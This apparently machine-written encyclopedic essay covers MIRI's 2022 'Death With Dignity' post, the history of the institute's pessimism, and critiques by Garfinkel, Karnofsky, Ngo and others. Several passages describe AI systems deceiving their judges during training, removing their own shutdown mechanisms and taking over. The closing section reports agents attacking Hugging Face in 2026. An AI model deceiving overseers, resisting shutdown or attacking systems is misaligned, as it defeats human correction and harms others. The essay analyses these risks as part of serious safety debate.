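# Working to raise humanity's odds of surviving AI while expecting to fail: MIRI's "Death With Dignity" proposal and its critics

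## MIRI and why its leaders came to expect failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, published the "Death With Dignity" proposal on 1 April 2022. He had come to think that artificial intelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and he advised people working to prevent this to aim at raising humanity's chances without counting on survival. He announced this as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

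Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend, even once it is more capable than they are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Doom means human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss, caused by AI. The probability a person assigns to it is often called P(doom). Because there are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, it is a matter of judgment, and two well-informed people can give very different figures.

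Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, it originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, though he already thought the stakes were extreme. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes his early "default scenario", in which the first AI able to rewrite itself gains nearly absolute physical power over the world. When he examined his assumption about morality more closely, he decided it was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem, now known as the alignment problem.

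Nate Soares joined MIRI in 2014 after working as a software engineer at Google, according to London Futurists' *The AI disconnect*. He later became MIRI's executive director and then its president.

Most of the argument took place in two overlapping communities. LessWrong is an internet forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. Its regulars like to state their beliefs as probabilities and argue over them at length. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. Many of them rank AI risk among the most important causes, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. MIRI's chance of success mattered to these readers because they were deciding whether to donate to it or work on the same problem.

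### Why they think alignment is hard

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case with how developers build AI systems today. Nobody writes a large neural network's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs score well, and the result is close to a black box. In their view, the score reflects only what the scorer can observe, so a system with the goals its makers intended can score the same as one that has other goals and behaves well because training rewards it. They are not reassured by the uncertainty about which goals a system would end up with. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us.

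An older form of the worry concerned goals that a programmer writes down. In 2014, MIRI gave the example of an AI instructed to maximise human happiness, which might find that the most efficient way is to take over the world and put each person in a padded cell with a heroin drip. The AI would understand that nobody had wanted this, but its goal would give it no reason to care. The makers of trained networks do not write the goal directly, which adds another way for the result to differ from what they asked for.

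Good behaviour in training might also fail to carry over to a far more capable system. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 reasons for pessimism, argues that training alone cannot align a powerful AI, because such an AI will meet problems unlike any in its training. Developers who watch a weak system in safe conditions still cannot rehearse the situation in which a system is able to kill them. Switching the machine off might also fail, since an AI smart enough to remove its shutdown mechanism would have a motive to do so, whatever its goal. MIRI uses the term "corrigibility" for the unsolved problem of building an AI that accepts correction.

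Yudkowsky expects these difficulties to be fatal because he thinks humanity will not get to retry. Engineers usually get things wrong at first and learn from their failures. *AGI Ruin* says that ordinary human science could overcome every difficulty it lists, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky gives an example from neural networks, which researchers built for decades with a mathematical function called the sigmoid before they discovered and adopted a simpler one, the ReLU, that worked better. Alignment may have equally simple answers, but humanity would need them by the "first critical try", the first time it runs a system that could kill everyone, because a failure then would leave nobody to try again.

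The argument depends mostly on this step, so critics have attacked it. If a dangerous system shows warning signs while people can still contain it, the other difficulties look much more like ordinary engineering. *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (Noosphere89, 2024) opens a long rebuttal by disputing the claim about the first critical try, and a version of the same objection came from inside MIRI more than a decade earlier.

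### The "medium probability" debate

In 2013 a LessWrong user asked *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, referring to a claim by Yudkowsky and others. The question drew 146 comments. "Medium" probably meant a lower probability than the word suggests. Three years later, Soares's best guess was that the term came from discussions of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a gigantic reward at a minuscule probability. Yudkowsky wanted to distinguish odds like a lottery ticket's, which people can ignore in practice, from odds like 1% or 10%, which they can reasonably act on.

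He told the thread that success most obviously meant actually building a Friendly AI. He was hopeful because almost nobody else was trying. If this were a regular piece of mathematics, people would expect money and researchers to produce progress, and he saw no reason why important problems must be harder than unimportant ones. A commenter called Furcas replied that getting even 80% of the way to a solution would be worth nothing if everyone died first. MIRI had only one chance, Furcas argued, and it was racing people who had the easier task of building any AI, safe or not.

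Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, rejected Furcas's combination of views, which was that doom was probable and that, if humanity survived, there was perhaps a 50% chance that MIRI had mattered. Shulman argued that an AI that is not vastly superhuman can be controlled much as humans can, and that its designers can also alter it, test copies of it and read its internal states. Such AIs could then help with safety research. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, he argued, a few hundred AIs that were not especially brilliant but thought 1,200 times as fast should manage it in less than a month. (Fifty years of work at that speed takes about fifteen days.) Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that this would be safe. He argued that such AIs might speed up AI research more than they helped with the philosophical side of making AI friendly, and that nobody could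 properly supervise fifty years of work in a month.

Shulman also questioned why anyone needed the probability to be "medium". Most laboratories that look for a malaria vaccine will not find one, but they are still worth funding. He thought MIRI had reduced the risk of extinction, though by less than ten percentage points, and that a reduction far smaller than ten points would justify its budget.

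Yudkowsky would not give a figure. He wrote that the impossible can sometimes be done, that he did not know how to estimate the chance of that, and that the way to win was to stay engaged with the problem and watch for openings. Shulman answered that entrepreneurs are overconfident whether they succeed or fail, and that a belief can motivate people without being true. Yudkowsky denied ever having recommended a belief he knew to be false. But a colleague, in an email posted to the thread, remembered him saying something to the effect that top-level research would be hard to do at an estimated 1% chance of success. The recollection is second-hand and loosely worded, but if it is right, Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal asks people to do something he himself once considered hard.

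### How hope declined, 2014 to 2021

Soares was gloomy from early on. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that he gave only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. That is the newspaper's paraphrase, and it is not quite a P(doom), since humanity could also survive by not building such a system. MIRI published a reply that corrected several points in the story but did not correct this figure. The field was still small, and MIRI said in the reply that it knew of the equivalent of about five full-time researchers worldwide doing technical work on making a self-improving, smarter-than-human AI safe.

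His estimate then rose for a time to a double-digit chance of survival, after a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought AI researchers together with people worried about the risk. Soares came away impressed by the spirit of cooperation and by how well some key figures seemed to understand the problem. He later told a colleague that he had lowered his estimate again, partly because the political situation got worse and partly because he decided that those figures had not understood the problem so well after all. Both changes came from his reading of other people rather than from any technical result.

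By October 2016, Soares, MIRI's director, had in effect adopted Furcas's distinction between progress and success. He reported that Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had made serious progress on two or perhaps three of the open problems the institute had set itself. But when asked again about the odds, he would still say only that MIRI had a better than 1% chance of ensuring that the first AGI designs would be easy to align. He called humanity's overall chance fairly low, with wide error bars.

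In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious research program to find alternatives to gradient descent, the method by which today's AI systems learn. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers step by step to improve its score, and it produces systems that are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a way to build a capable AI that would let people understand its thinking as they built it. It kept most of the work private. At the end of 2019 it described the progress as steady but the concrete results as disappointing.

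A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the research, and the leadership looked for a new plan. Lack of money does not explain the failure, since MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year and had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

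This failure is weaker evidence that alignment is hard than it might seem. Soares said that he did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory, and only the difficulty of the domain would count strongly against anyone else's chances. MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought remained before AGI, so the verdict depends on a forecast as well as on results. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most of the other proposals in the field, and the failure of their own project did not improve their view of the alternatives. It mainly took away the one plan in which they had placed real hope.

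The following September, Yudkowsky took questions from an invited group in an online chat, which MIRI published in November 2021. Asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator, he first said he did not know. The position looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a miracle, by which he meant a surprise that showed his model of the problem to be wrong in a helpful direction, and could prepare to make use of it. He thought this preparation probably looked like trying to "die with more dignity on the mainline" (the course of events he thought most likely), a phrase he echoed in the later proposal.

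When asked whether the problem was technical or social, Yudkowsky said it was technical. He argued that if the first project to reach AGI is careful and refuses to run its system at a dangerous level of power, someone less careful will build the same thing three months or two years later. To stop them, the careful project would need an AI powerful enough to intervene in the world, and aligning such an AI is too hard to finish in the time available. One participant objected that this sounded like a coordination failure, since humanity could agree not to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical relative to any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible.

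The objection deserves a fuller answer, because whether the problem counts as technical depends on how much cooperation one thinks possible. A reader who expects more of governments than Yudkowsky did will see a way out that he had ruled out in advance. MIRI has put policy and communications ahead of research since 2023. Andrew Critch, another researcher in the field, did prompt Yudkowsky to add a warning to the published transcript that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible will not try.

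More conversations with other researchers followed over the winter. The last, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), appeared in March, a few weeks before the "Death With Dignity" post.

By then, some readers had stopped arguing about the forecast and started asking what it would mean for them. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* (Demaree, 2021) set aside the debate over Yudkowsky's model and proposed pretending that it was true. Demaree no longer endorses the piece, but the question of what to do if failure is likely and everyone's lives are at stake does not depend on his answer. A person who accepts the grim view could give up and enjoy the time left, stake everything on one desperate plan, quietly talk themselves into better odds so they can get up in the morning, or keep doing careful work that will probably not be enough.

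## The 2022 proposal: aim to raise the odds, not to survive

Yudkowsky's LessWrong post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" began by claiming that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he proposed that people do careful work to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Much of the post is an imagined dialogue in which he rejects a questioner's repeated attempts to find a loophole.

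Yudkowsky dismissed the existing research in a few sentences. He said that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew that it had not. He thought the schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, were too complicated to work in practice before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroyed the world. He expected Chris Olah's attempts to read what happens inside neural networks to produce, at best, a speculative warning that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators.

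He then imagined someone at DeepMind delivering that warning. Management asks what to do about it, and the person has no answer, because seeing that a system may be planning to kill you does not tell you how to build one that isn't. The managers go ahead, and the warning sign soon disappears. They continue because they cannot be certain that the system has such a plan or would carry it out, their competitors are close behind, and stopping would not help anyway if the pessimists are right.

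Someone who believes this will find it hard to keep working. Doubling humanity's chance of survival from 40% to 80% would feel like the most important thing anyone had ever done, but doubling it from 0.01% to 0.02% would feel like nothing. Yudkowsky rounded such figures down and wrote of doubling the chance "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that people change their goal from seeing humanity survive, which they probably never will, to making survival a little more likely, which they can do even if everyone dies later. He playfully added that a person who earns humanity one point of dignity earns a hundred for themselves.

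By "dignity" Yudkowsky meant a contribution to humanity's log odds of survival, a scale on which each doubling of the odds counts the same, however low they start. He immediately rejected the phrase's ordinary suggestion of accepting death calmly. He asked how giving up would raise the odds, and said that he would go on regretting the death of his planet.

Yudkowsky explains the idea by comparing different ways for everyone to die. In the worst, nobody sees the danger or tries to stop it. It is a little better if a few people understood the problem, even if nobody listened. He also gives credit for a heroic attempt to adapt Olah's methods to the newest system, even if it fails because the system's format has changed slightly and nobody has time to redo the work. He gives more credit if the attempt succeeds and the managers hear the warning before they overrule it. It is more dignified still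 if DeepMind and the AI company Anthropic both hold back, and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world about a year later.

Yudkowsky judged people's work by what would have happened without it. He argued that if Chris Olah had never existed, it would be much more likely that nobody even tried to read a dangerous system's intentions. By that standard, Olah has already earned some dignity, whether or not the work is ever finished.

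Yudkowsky defended MIRI's failure in the same way. Before the institute tried, nobody could be sure that alignment was too hard for it, and a serious effort might have been enough. He thought it would be much sadder to reach the end without knowing. MIRI could have chosen easy problems that gave an illusion of progress, but then nobody would have worked on the hard ones. This is a fair defence of the decision to try, but it does not address how well MIRI chose its approach or carried it out.

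### Preparing for a miracle

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for the proposal, which he called its real subtext. If a miracle happens and alignment turns out to be easier than his model implies, people will need to be ready to take advantage of it. A laboratory with no tools for looking inside its systems, and nobody who understands the danger, could come across a workable idea and fail to use it. The work that makes defeat more dignified would also prepare people to use a miracle, and with enough of that work, perhaps nobody has to die.

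He took back most of this hope in the next few lines. When an engineer is badly wrong about rocketry, he argued, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than expected and for an unforeseen reason, rather than landing on target with half the fuel. He also did not expect fear to make people more careful. He told readers to prepare for good luck without becoming emotionally invested in it, and he argued separately against plans that assume one particular piece of luck.

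Yudkowsky had expressed these ideas before April. In a conversation that MIRI published the previous November, he connected dignity with miracles, and a participant asked him what dying with more dignity would look like in practice. He offered few specifics. He suggested that national-security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing an AGI's code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch. He also suggested that more AGI projects might become secretive, and that any that succeeded might agree not to race each other. He was not sure that any of this was possible, and he asked people to talk to him before they tried it. He said that none of it would save anyone without technical progress.

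In particular, Yudkowsky wanted to have ready a sizeable machine-learning project with trustworthy staff who would not publish their results. He had a few ideas that he could test only in such a project, and none seemed to exist. He thought that any world that got a miracle would plausibly need one too, because the miracle's discoverers would need time to turn it into a safe system. If they had published every step until the last few months, a competitor could build an unsafe system in about three more months. He therefore wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries even from most of their colleagues, without losing pay or promotion. Such secrecy could be indispensable if humanity got lucky, though it would probably not save anyone on the course of events he expected.

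In a preface to the same transcript, Yudkowsky wrote that it is better for the world to end in a year than immediately, and added that maybe the horse will sing. This refers to an old story in which a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, because a lot can happen in a year. Yet when a participant asked about stirring up public fear to slow every AI project, Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for if everyone died at the end.

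The two remarks are consistent if the value of a delay depends on how it is achieved. Yudkowsky worried that a frightened public would make it impossible to run the project that could take advantage of a miracle, or would hand the work to a government, which he thought would be worse. The participant answered that this was possible but not almost certain, and that public hostility had surely slowed human genetic modification by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the public had rejected its good and bad uses alike and had driven the science into other countries. MIRI's turn to policy and communications in 2023 suggests that its leaders later became more willing to risk frightening the public.

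### What was a joke, and what MIRI's position was

At the end of the 2022 post, the questioner asks whether it is just a joke, since it is dated April 1. Yudkowsky says that of course it is, then corrects himself and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really become that desperate. When pressed, he says that only the reader can decide which mental world to live in, and that the reader should decide by finding out what is true.

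He had explained the purpose of this a few lines earlier. He thought people should be able to discuss their situation plainly even if some who overheard them panicked, but he wanted anyone who could not bear the argument to be able to dismiss it as a joke and leave.

The joke also confused readers who wanted to stay. One asked whether "Death With Dignity" was MIRI's policy. Rob Bensinger, then MIRI's communications lead, wrote a long reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed before he posted it. As far as he knew, only the title and the last answer were jokes, and the rest was what Yudkowsky believed, with no more exaggeration than his posts usually contain. He thought the title was funny partly because it makes no sense, since neither a high P(doom) nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy.

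Bensinger then went through five things the title might mean and accepted only one: the largest group in MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low, and MIRI would plan accordingly. He did not think this was a big change, since Soares had already been gloomy in 2014. Researchers still chose their own direction without needing approval from Soares or Yudkowsky.

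He denied that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. In a survey he had run a year before, five MIRI researchers put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them saw at least a 30% chance of avoiding one. He warned that five answers might not represent the team. MIRI would not require its staff to hold a particular P(doom) or to think in terms of dignity. It had not given up on reducing the risk, and it would become more optimistic if the situation started to look better.

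The zeros were not literal either. Doubling zero still gives zero, so a literal reading would make the proposal pointless. Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, complained of having no idea which small number Yudkowsky meant. Bensinger said that if Yudkowsky told him one in a billion, he would be shocked and would probably not believe it. One in 100,000 was much lower than his own estimate, but it did not make him think there had been a misunderstanding.

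Other readers objected to the form of the post. One argued that its ambiguity gave MIRI deniability for extreme claims with little support, and wanted MIRI's leadership to issue a clarification independently of Yudkowsky. Another thought it was mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity on such a bleak subject when so many readers treated Yudkowsky as an authority.

Another objection was that Yudkowsky had violated his own standards, since elsewhere in the post he rejects lying to keep people calm. A commenter argued that if he did believe things were this desperate, the last answer was a lie, because people normally say "April Fool" when the joke is over. The counter-argument was that a lie has to be intended to deceive, and that a person who claims to be a teapot deceives nobody. But one reader in the same thread wrote that the matter was still unclear and that the post might be a joke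 after all.

The critics seem to be right about the form. Bensinger himself called the title a mistake and said he had complained about it before publication. He also thought the line about a "preview" was too plausible to work as a joke. The charge of deniability is weaker, because Yudkowsky had published much the same outlook under his own name five months earlier, and not as a joke.

The complaint that Yudkowsky had announced a strategy without giving one is harder to answer. Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter, thanked Bensinger for the clarification but told him that some people felt they had been "hung out to dry". Yudkowsky appeared to think that almost every approach to alignment would fail, including those of people outside MIRI, and he had not told these people what to do instead.

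Bensinger replied that people should think about which miracles were relatively plausible, what evidence would quickly reveal each one, and how to respond if it appeared. He also wanted them to build teams in advance. For example, Redwood Research, then a new alignment organisation, might become world-class at running machine-learning experiments, so that the capacity would exist when someone needed it. He favoured finding ways to understand the models that current methods produce, or finding other methods that produce more understandable ones. His reply is closer to a strategy than anything in the post. It is also more hopeful, because Bensinger still thought that alignment research was the most likely source of a crucial good surprise, and he suspected that Yudkowsky might disagree.

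### Changing the goal or changing the belief

Cleo Nardo condensed the argument in *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*. People who care a great deal about humanity surviving this century, but think nothing they can do has a decent chance of bringing that about, often do nothing, even though some options are still better than others. Nardo sees three ways to avoid this. They could change their psychology so that bad odds no longer stop them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could persuade themselves that something they can do makes survival likely, which Nardo calls "hope" and describes as a popular trick among pessimists about AI. Or they could change their goal, which is what Nardo takes Yudkowsky to propose. Survival is all or nothing, but a person can raise its log odds by any amount, and so can make progress even from a hopeless position.

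Changing a belief and changing a goal can both make people act differently, but Nardo explains why changing a belief should do more damage. People's beliefs are connected, so those who convince themselves that their plan will work must also explain away the evidence against it, and will then make poor predictions about AI and silly decisions. Changing a goal does not distort other beliefs in this way, so people who work for dignity can accept bad news, because their goal does not depend on good news.

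In theory this is a large advantage. Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so if the effects of two projects are known, the one that adds more dignity also makes survival more likely. The two goals can lead to different choices about gambles, because dignity is measured in log odds.

Yudkowsky called the proposal a reframing, especially on an emotional level, which is more modest than a new goal. He insisted that his ultimate values were not open to change. In the comments he explained that the long-term aim is to raise the probability of survival. Dignity is a short-term aim, and pursuing it helps only if it translates correctly into the long-term one.

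The word "dignity" makes that translation harder. Devin, a reader who preferred to aim simply at not dying, argued that dignity was the wrong target if it differed even slightly from that goal. Devin compared two worlds in which a few people make a good deal of effort. In the first, the effort is misguided and everyone dies. In the second, it is well directed and humanity almost survives. To Devin, the two worlds had similar dignity. By Yudkowsky's definition, the second has much more, because only its effort raised the odds of survival. Someone who adopted the new goal but understood "dignity" in its ordinary sense could work hard and nobly on something useless.

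Some of Yudkowsky's own language encourages this mistake. He writes of a better look on humanity's tombstone, and he credits the heroic attempt that fails because of a change in format. If dignity is a contribution to the odds, that attempt deserves credit only for the chance it had beforehand, not for its heroism. Nardo runs into the same difficulty with a comparison to soldiers who respond to awful odds by resolving to fight to their last breath, without believing that a miracle will save them. But an army's best chance may be to retreat.

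These mistakes are still easier to catch than a false belief. People who have drifted into noble but useless work know the odds and can check at any time whether their work improves them. Talking yourself into optimism damages the judgement you need to notice the mistake. Nardo's ranking therefore seems right, provided that people who adopt the substitute goal do keep checking.

The comparison also assumes that Yudkowsky's estimate is right. One commenter on the post put the probability of success at about 30%, close to what three of the five MIRI researchers in Bensinger's survey had implied. People who hold that estimate can reasonably hope for survival and aim at it directly. The proposal's usefulness to a reader therefore depends first on how likely they think doom is.

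## Settling how likely doom is before choosing an attitude

Yudkowsky wrote the 2022 proposal for people who think humanity will almost certainly fail, so anyone considering it needs to decide first whether they agree. Their attitude should follow from their estimate of the odds. If their attitude shapes the estimate instead, the estimate reflects their mood more than the state of AI, and it can lead them to choose the wrong work.

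Critch's warning that pessimism can be self-fulfilling is a partial exception. It is a reason to include people's reactions in the estimate, but not to report a more hopeful figure than one believes.

Hope can easily lower an estimate of doom. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum split the question into 11 claims, gave each a probability, and calculated a P(doom) of about 37.5%. This seemed "far too high", so the writer corrected for biases and omissions and ended up at 3.38%. Such corrections can be legitimate, since a calculation like this leaves a lot out, but someone whose first answer was 3% might never have looked for any. Yudkowsky suspects something similar of people who accept his arguments but give lower odds of doom. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* (Bardoonii, 2026) quotes him accusing them of enacting "the ritual of the young optimistic scientist".

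Gloom can distort an estimate too. People who pride themselves on facing a bleak truth, or whose friends and jobs are tied to it, have something to lose from good news. A sceptic on the same forum argued in 2023 that selection effects influence which arguments people discover and pass on. People who already fear AI do much of the searching for arguments, so they may find more reasons for fear than for comfort. Bensinger denied that MIRI was making pessimism part of its identity. He also wanted high and low estimates to get the same scrutiny, because both are factual claims.

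### What MIRI's researchers answered

Even at MIRI, not everyone thought doom was nearly certain. The five answers that Bensinger cited in 2022 (66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%) came from a survey he ran in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

The five figures answer his second question, about how likely it was that the future's overall value would fall drastically short of what it could have been because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". This covers more than extinction, and one respondent pointed out that even a future far better than the present could count. The 2022 post predicted a narrower outcome, that everyone would die, so the same five people would probably have given that a somewhat lower probability.

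The survey went to 17 people who worked at MIRI. Only five respondents said they worked there, though others may have been among the 17 respondents who gave no affiliation. Five answers are too few to establish what a typical MIRI researcher thought, but they do show that the staff disagreed. Bensinger did not think the range of views had changed much by the following April.

Across all 44 respondents, the median answer to the same question was 30%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did, and he accepted that this cast some doubt on his claim.

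The answers also depended heavily on how people read the question. One respondent answered 50% but said the most plausible narrow reading would lower this to about 15%. Another answered 96% but would have said 85% if the question had excluded disasters that the AI's owners did not care to prevent. When Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked the field about existential catastrophe from AI in the same year, the median answer was only 10%, although they had worded their question more broadly and expected higher answers.

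### Garfinkel on trusting Yudkowsky

Most readers of the 2022 post could not judge the technical case, so they had to decide how far to trust its author, Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought many trusted Yudkowsky too much. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argues that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other intelligent people who have studied the subject at length.

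His evidence of excessive deference was the reaction to "Death With Dignity". The post alarmed many people even though it contained no substantial new argument for doom, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. This is suggestive, but some readers had already seen the arguments in the conversations that MIRI published over the winter. Readers also learned from the despair of MIRI's founder how his research was going.

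Garfinkel then went through Yudkowsky's record, including two forecasts that failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet to arrive by 2010, and he thought it would wipe out humanity by default. Garfinkel believes this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which was meant to build a superintelligence before such nanotechnology arrived. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

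In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could improve its own code and would need little computing power. He thought economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, though only in the last stage, once the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, and both have been central to progress since. But he did not foresee modern AI either, and he praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

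The other cases are about overconfidence in arguments, so they are harder to settle. Yudkowsky has recalled once putting the odds of survival at around 50%. In Garfinkel's view, his case at that time had important gaps and depended on a very sudden leap in AI ability. In 2016 Yudkowsky prominently used "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from a theorem about rational choice. Critics including the alignment researcher Rohin Shah later argued that the theorem implies little about how such systems will behave. Garfinkel also complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

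Garfinkel admitted he had picked the examples because they were unfavourable. After a long discussion, he conceded he had not properly defended his main claim about how much to defer, and said he might drop the coherence case. He still thought the nanotechnology forecast was relevant despite its age, because it closely resembled the current one. In both cases, Yudkowsky was highly confident that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

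Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to the method, arguing that people who break new ground will get things wrong and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Cautious people have cleaner records partly because they make few large claims, and if everyone defers to them, original thinkers lose their influence. Ngo wanted readers to give the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more weight than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but replied that this did not make his probabilities reliable.

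Ngo and Shah then argued over whether the exact probabilities matter. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. If that figure is right, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic is worth only one ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, because AI kills everyone anyway in nearly every future. Shah's own figure was below 50%, which would leave the pandemic work with more than half its value. A funder would spend money very differently depending on which figure they adopted.

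Ngo answered that people should correct Yudkowsky's figures for overconfidence rather than adopt them unchanged, and then give the corrected worldview substantial weight. His example was an organisation whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and Ngo only 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's confidence gives 45%. Giving that figure 30% of the weight and Ngo's own figure the rest yields about 20%, which makes the organisation worth about twice what Ngo alone would have thought. Ngo considered a factor of two small for such decisions.

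Ngo agreed with Shah that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, and for a reader of "Death With Dignity" this concession matters more than the points Ngo disputed. Halving a 99.99% probability of doom leaves about a 50% chance of survival, which is far from hopeless. We can't tell from Garfinkel's selected cases how often Yudkowsky is right, and they don't refute any of his arguments about AI. But they do show that his confidence is a poor substitute for those arguments. The near-zero odds of survival are the claim in Yudkowsky's post that readers had the least reason to take on trust.

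### Karnofsky on succeeding by luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagreed with the estimate itself. In "Success without dignity" (2023), he imagined that the groups working on AI risk would grow no larger or more influential and would make no surprising discoveries. He still gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He called his account vague and hand-wavy, and offered it as a picture of how things could go well.

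Karnofsky's story begins with a company that trains an AI of roughly human ability, first on a huge body of human writing and then by having people reward good answers. He thought this was dangerous by default, because the AI might discover that deceiving its judges earns more reward. But it might also have picked up the ordinary human idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and a little more training might get it to act on that idea. Even modest audits by the company could make deception too hard for an AI of this level.

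The company then adds some imperfect checks. It trains other AIs to make the strongest case they can that a system is dangerous. Its testers try hard to provoke bad behaviour so that training can remove it. With luck, researchers also find a way to train a system on its own internal states and penalise dishonesty. Karnofsky could name ways for each check to fail, but he thought commercial motives might be enough to get companies to invest in them.

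Safe systems would not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. But by this point a great many AIs would be available to do safety research, look for evidence of danger and monitor other developers. Karnofsky hoped they would find a cheap method of alignment that still works for more capable systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict controls. They might also fix software flaws so thoroughly that people could contain even very capable AIs. In any of these cases, safe AIs could come to outnumber dangerous ones and use that advantage to remain the majority.

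Karnofsky listed the main objections he had heard. AIs might become far more capable than their supervisors so quickly that nobody could use a safe human-level system first. Soares had argued to him that even human-level ability may be very hard to get without the AI having the wrong kind of ambitious goals. Destruction may also be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous AIs could defeat many safe ones. Karnofsky found all three plausible but thought each was less than 50% likely.

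That is less reassuring than it sounds, because any one of them, if true, could make his story fail. If each independently had a 40% chance of being true, the chance that all three were false would be only about 22%, and the checks would still have to work. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that his modest claim of more than 10% is easier to defend than a comfortable optimism, which he did not claim. Part of his picture is also out of date. In 2023 the leading models had received only a little reinforcement learning, which he found encouraging, though he guessed that this would get worse. Companies have since made reinforcement learning a major part of training.

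Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reasoning in 2022. He wrote that if a scheme in an untested field seems to have a 40% chance of working, it has no chance in real life, because so many unforeseen things go wrong. Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson from history. He thought most successful human efforts look like a "dumpster fire" up close, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example.

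The underlying disagreement is about which outcome needs explaining. Karnofsky treated an AI takeover as a fairly specific event, so he thought people who are nearly certain of it have to prove their case. Yudkowsky thought survival was the narrow outcome because it requires almost everything to go right. The smallpox example does not settle this, because doctors could try again after a failure, and Yudkowsky denies that humanity will get to do so with AI.

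Karnofsky also suspected that some people's preferences about what to work on influenced their estimates. If humanity needs a miracle to survive, brilliant research is nearly all that matters, and people who dislike public relations and politics can ignore them. He said he didn't normally like making such accusations and wasn't emotionally attached to his own view. His suspicion is a reason to give less weight to the estimates of people who enjoy that kind of research, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

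### The post's forecasts and the events of 2026

Yudkowsky also predicted how people would behave, and some of those predictions can now be checked. He expected that managers who heard a system might be planning to deceive them would find reasons to carry on. In 2026, managers at two companies did stop some work. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

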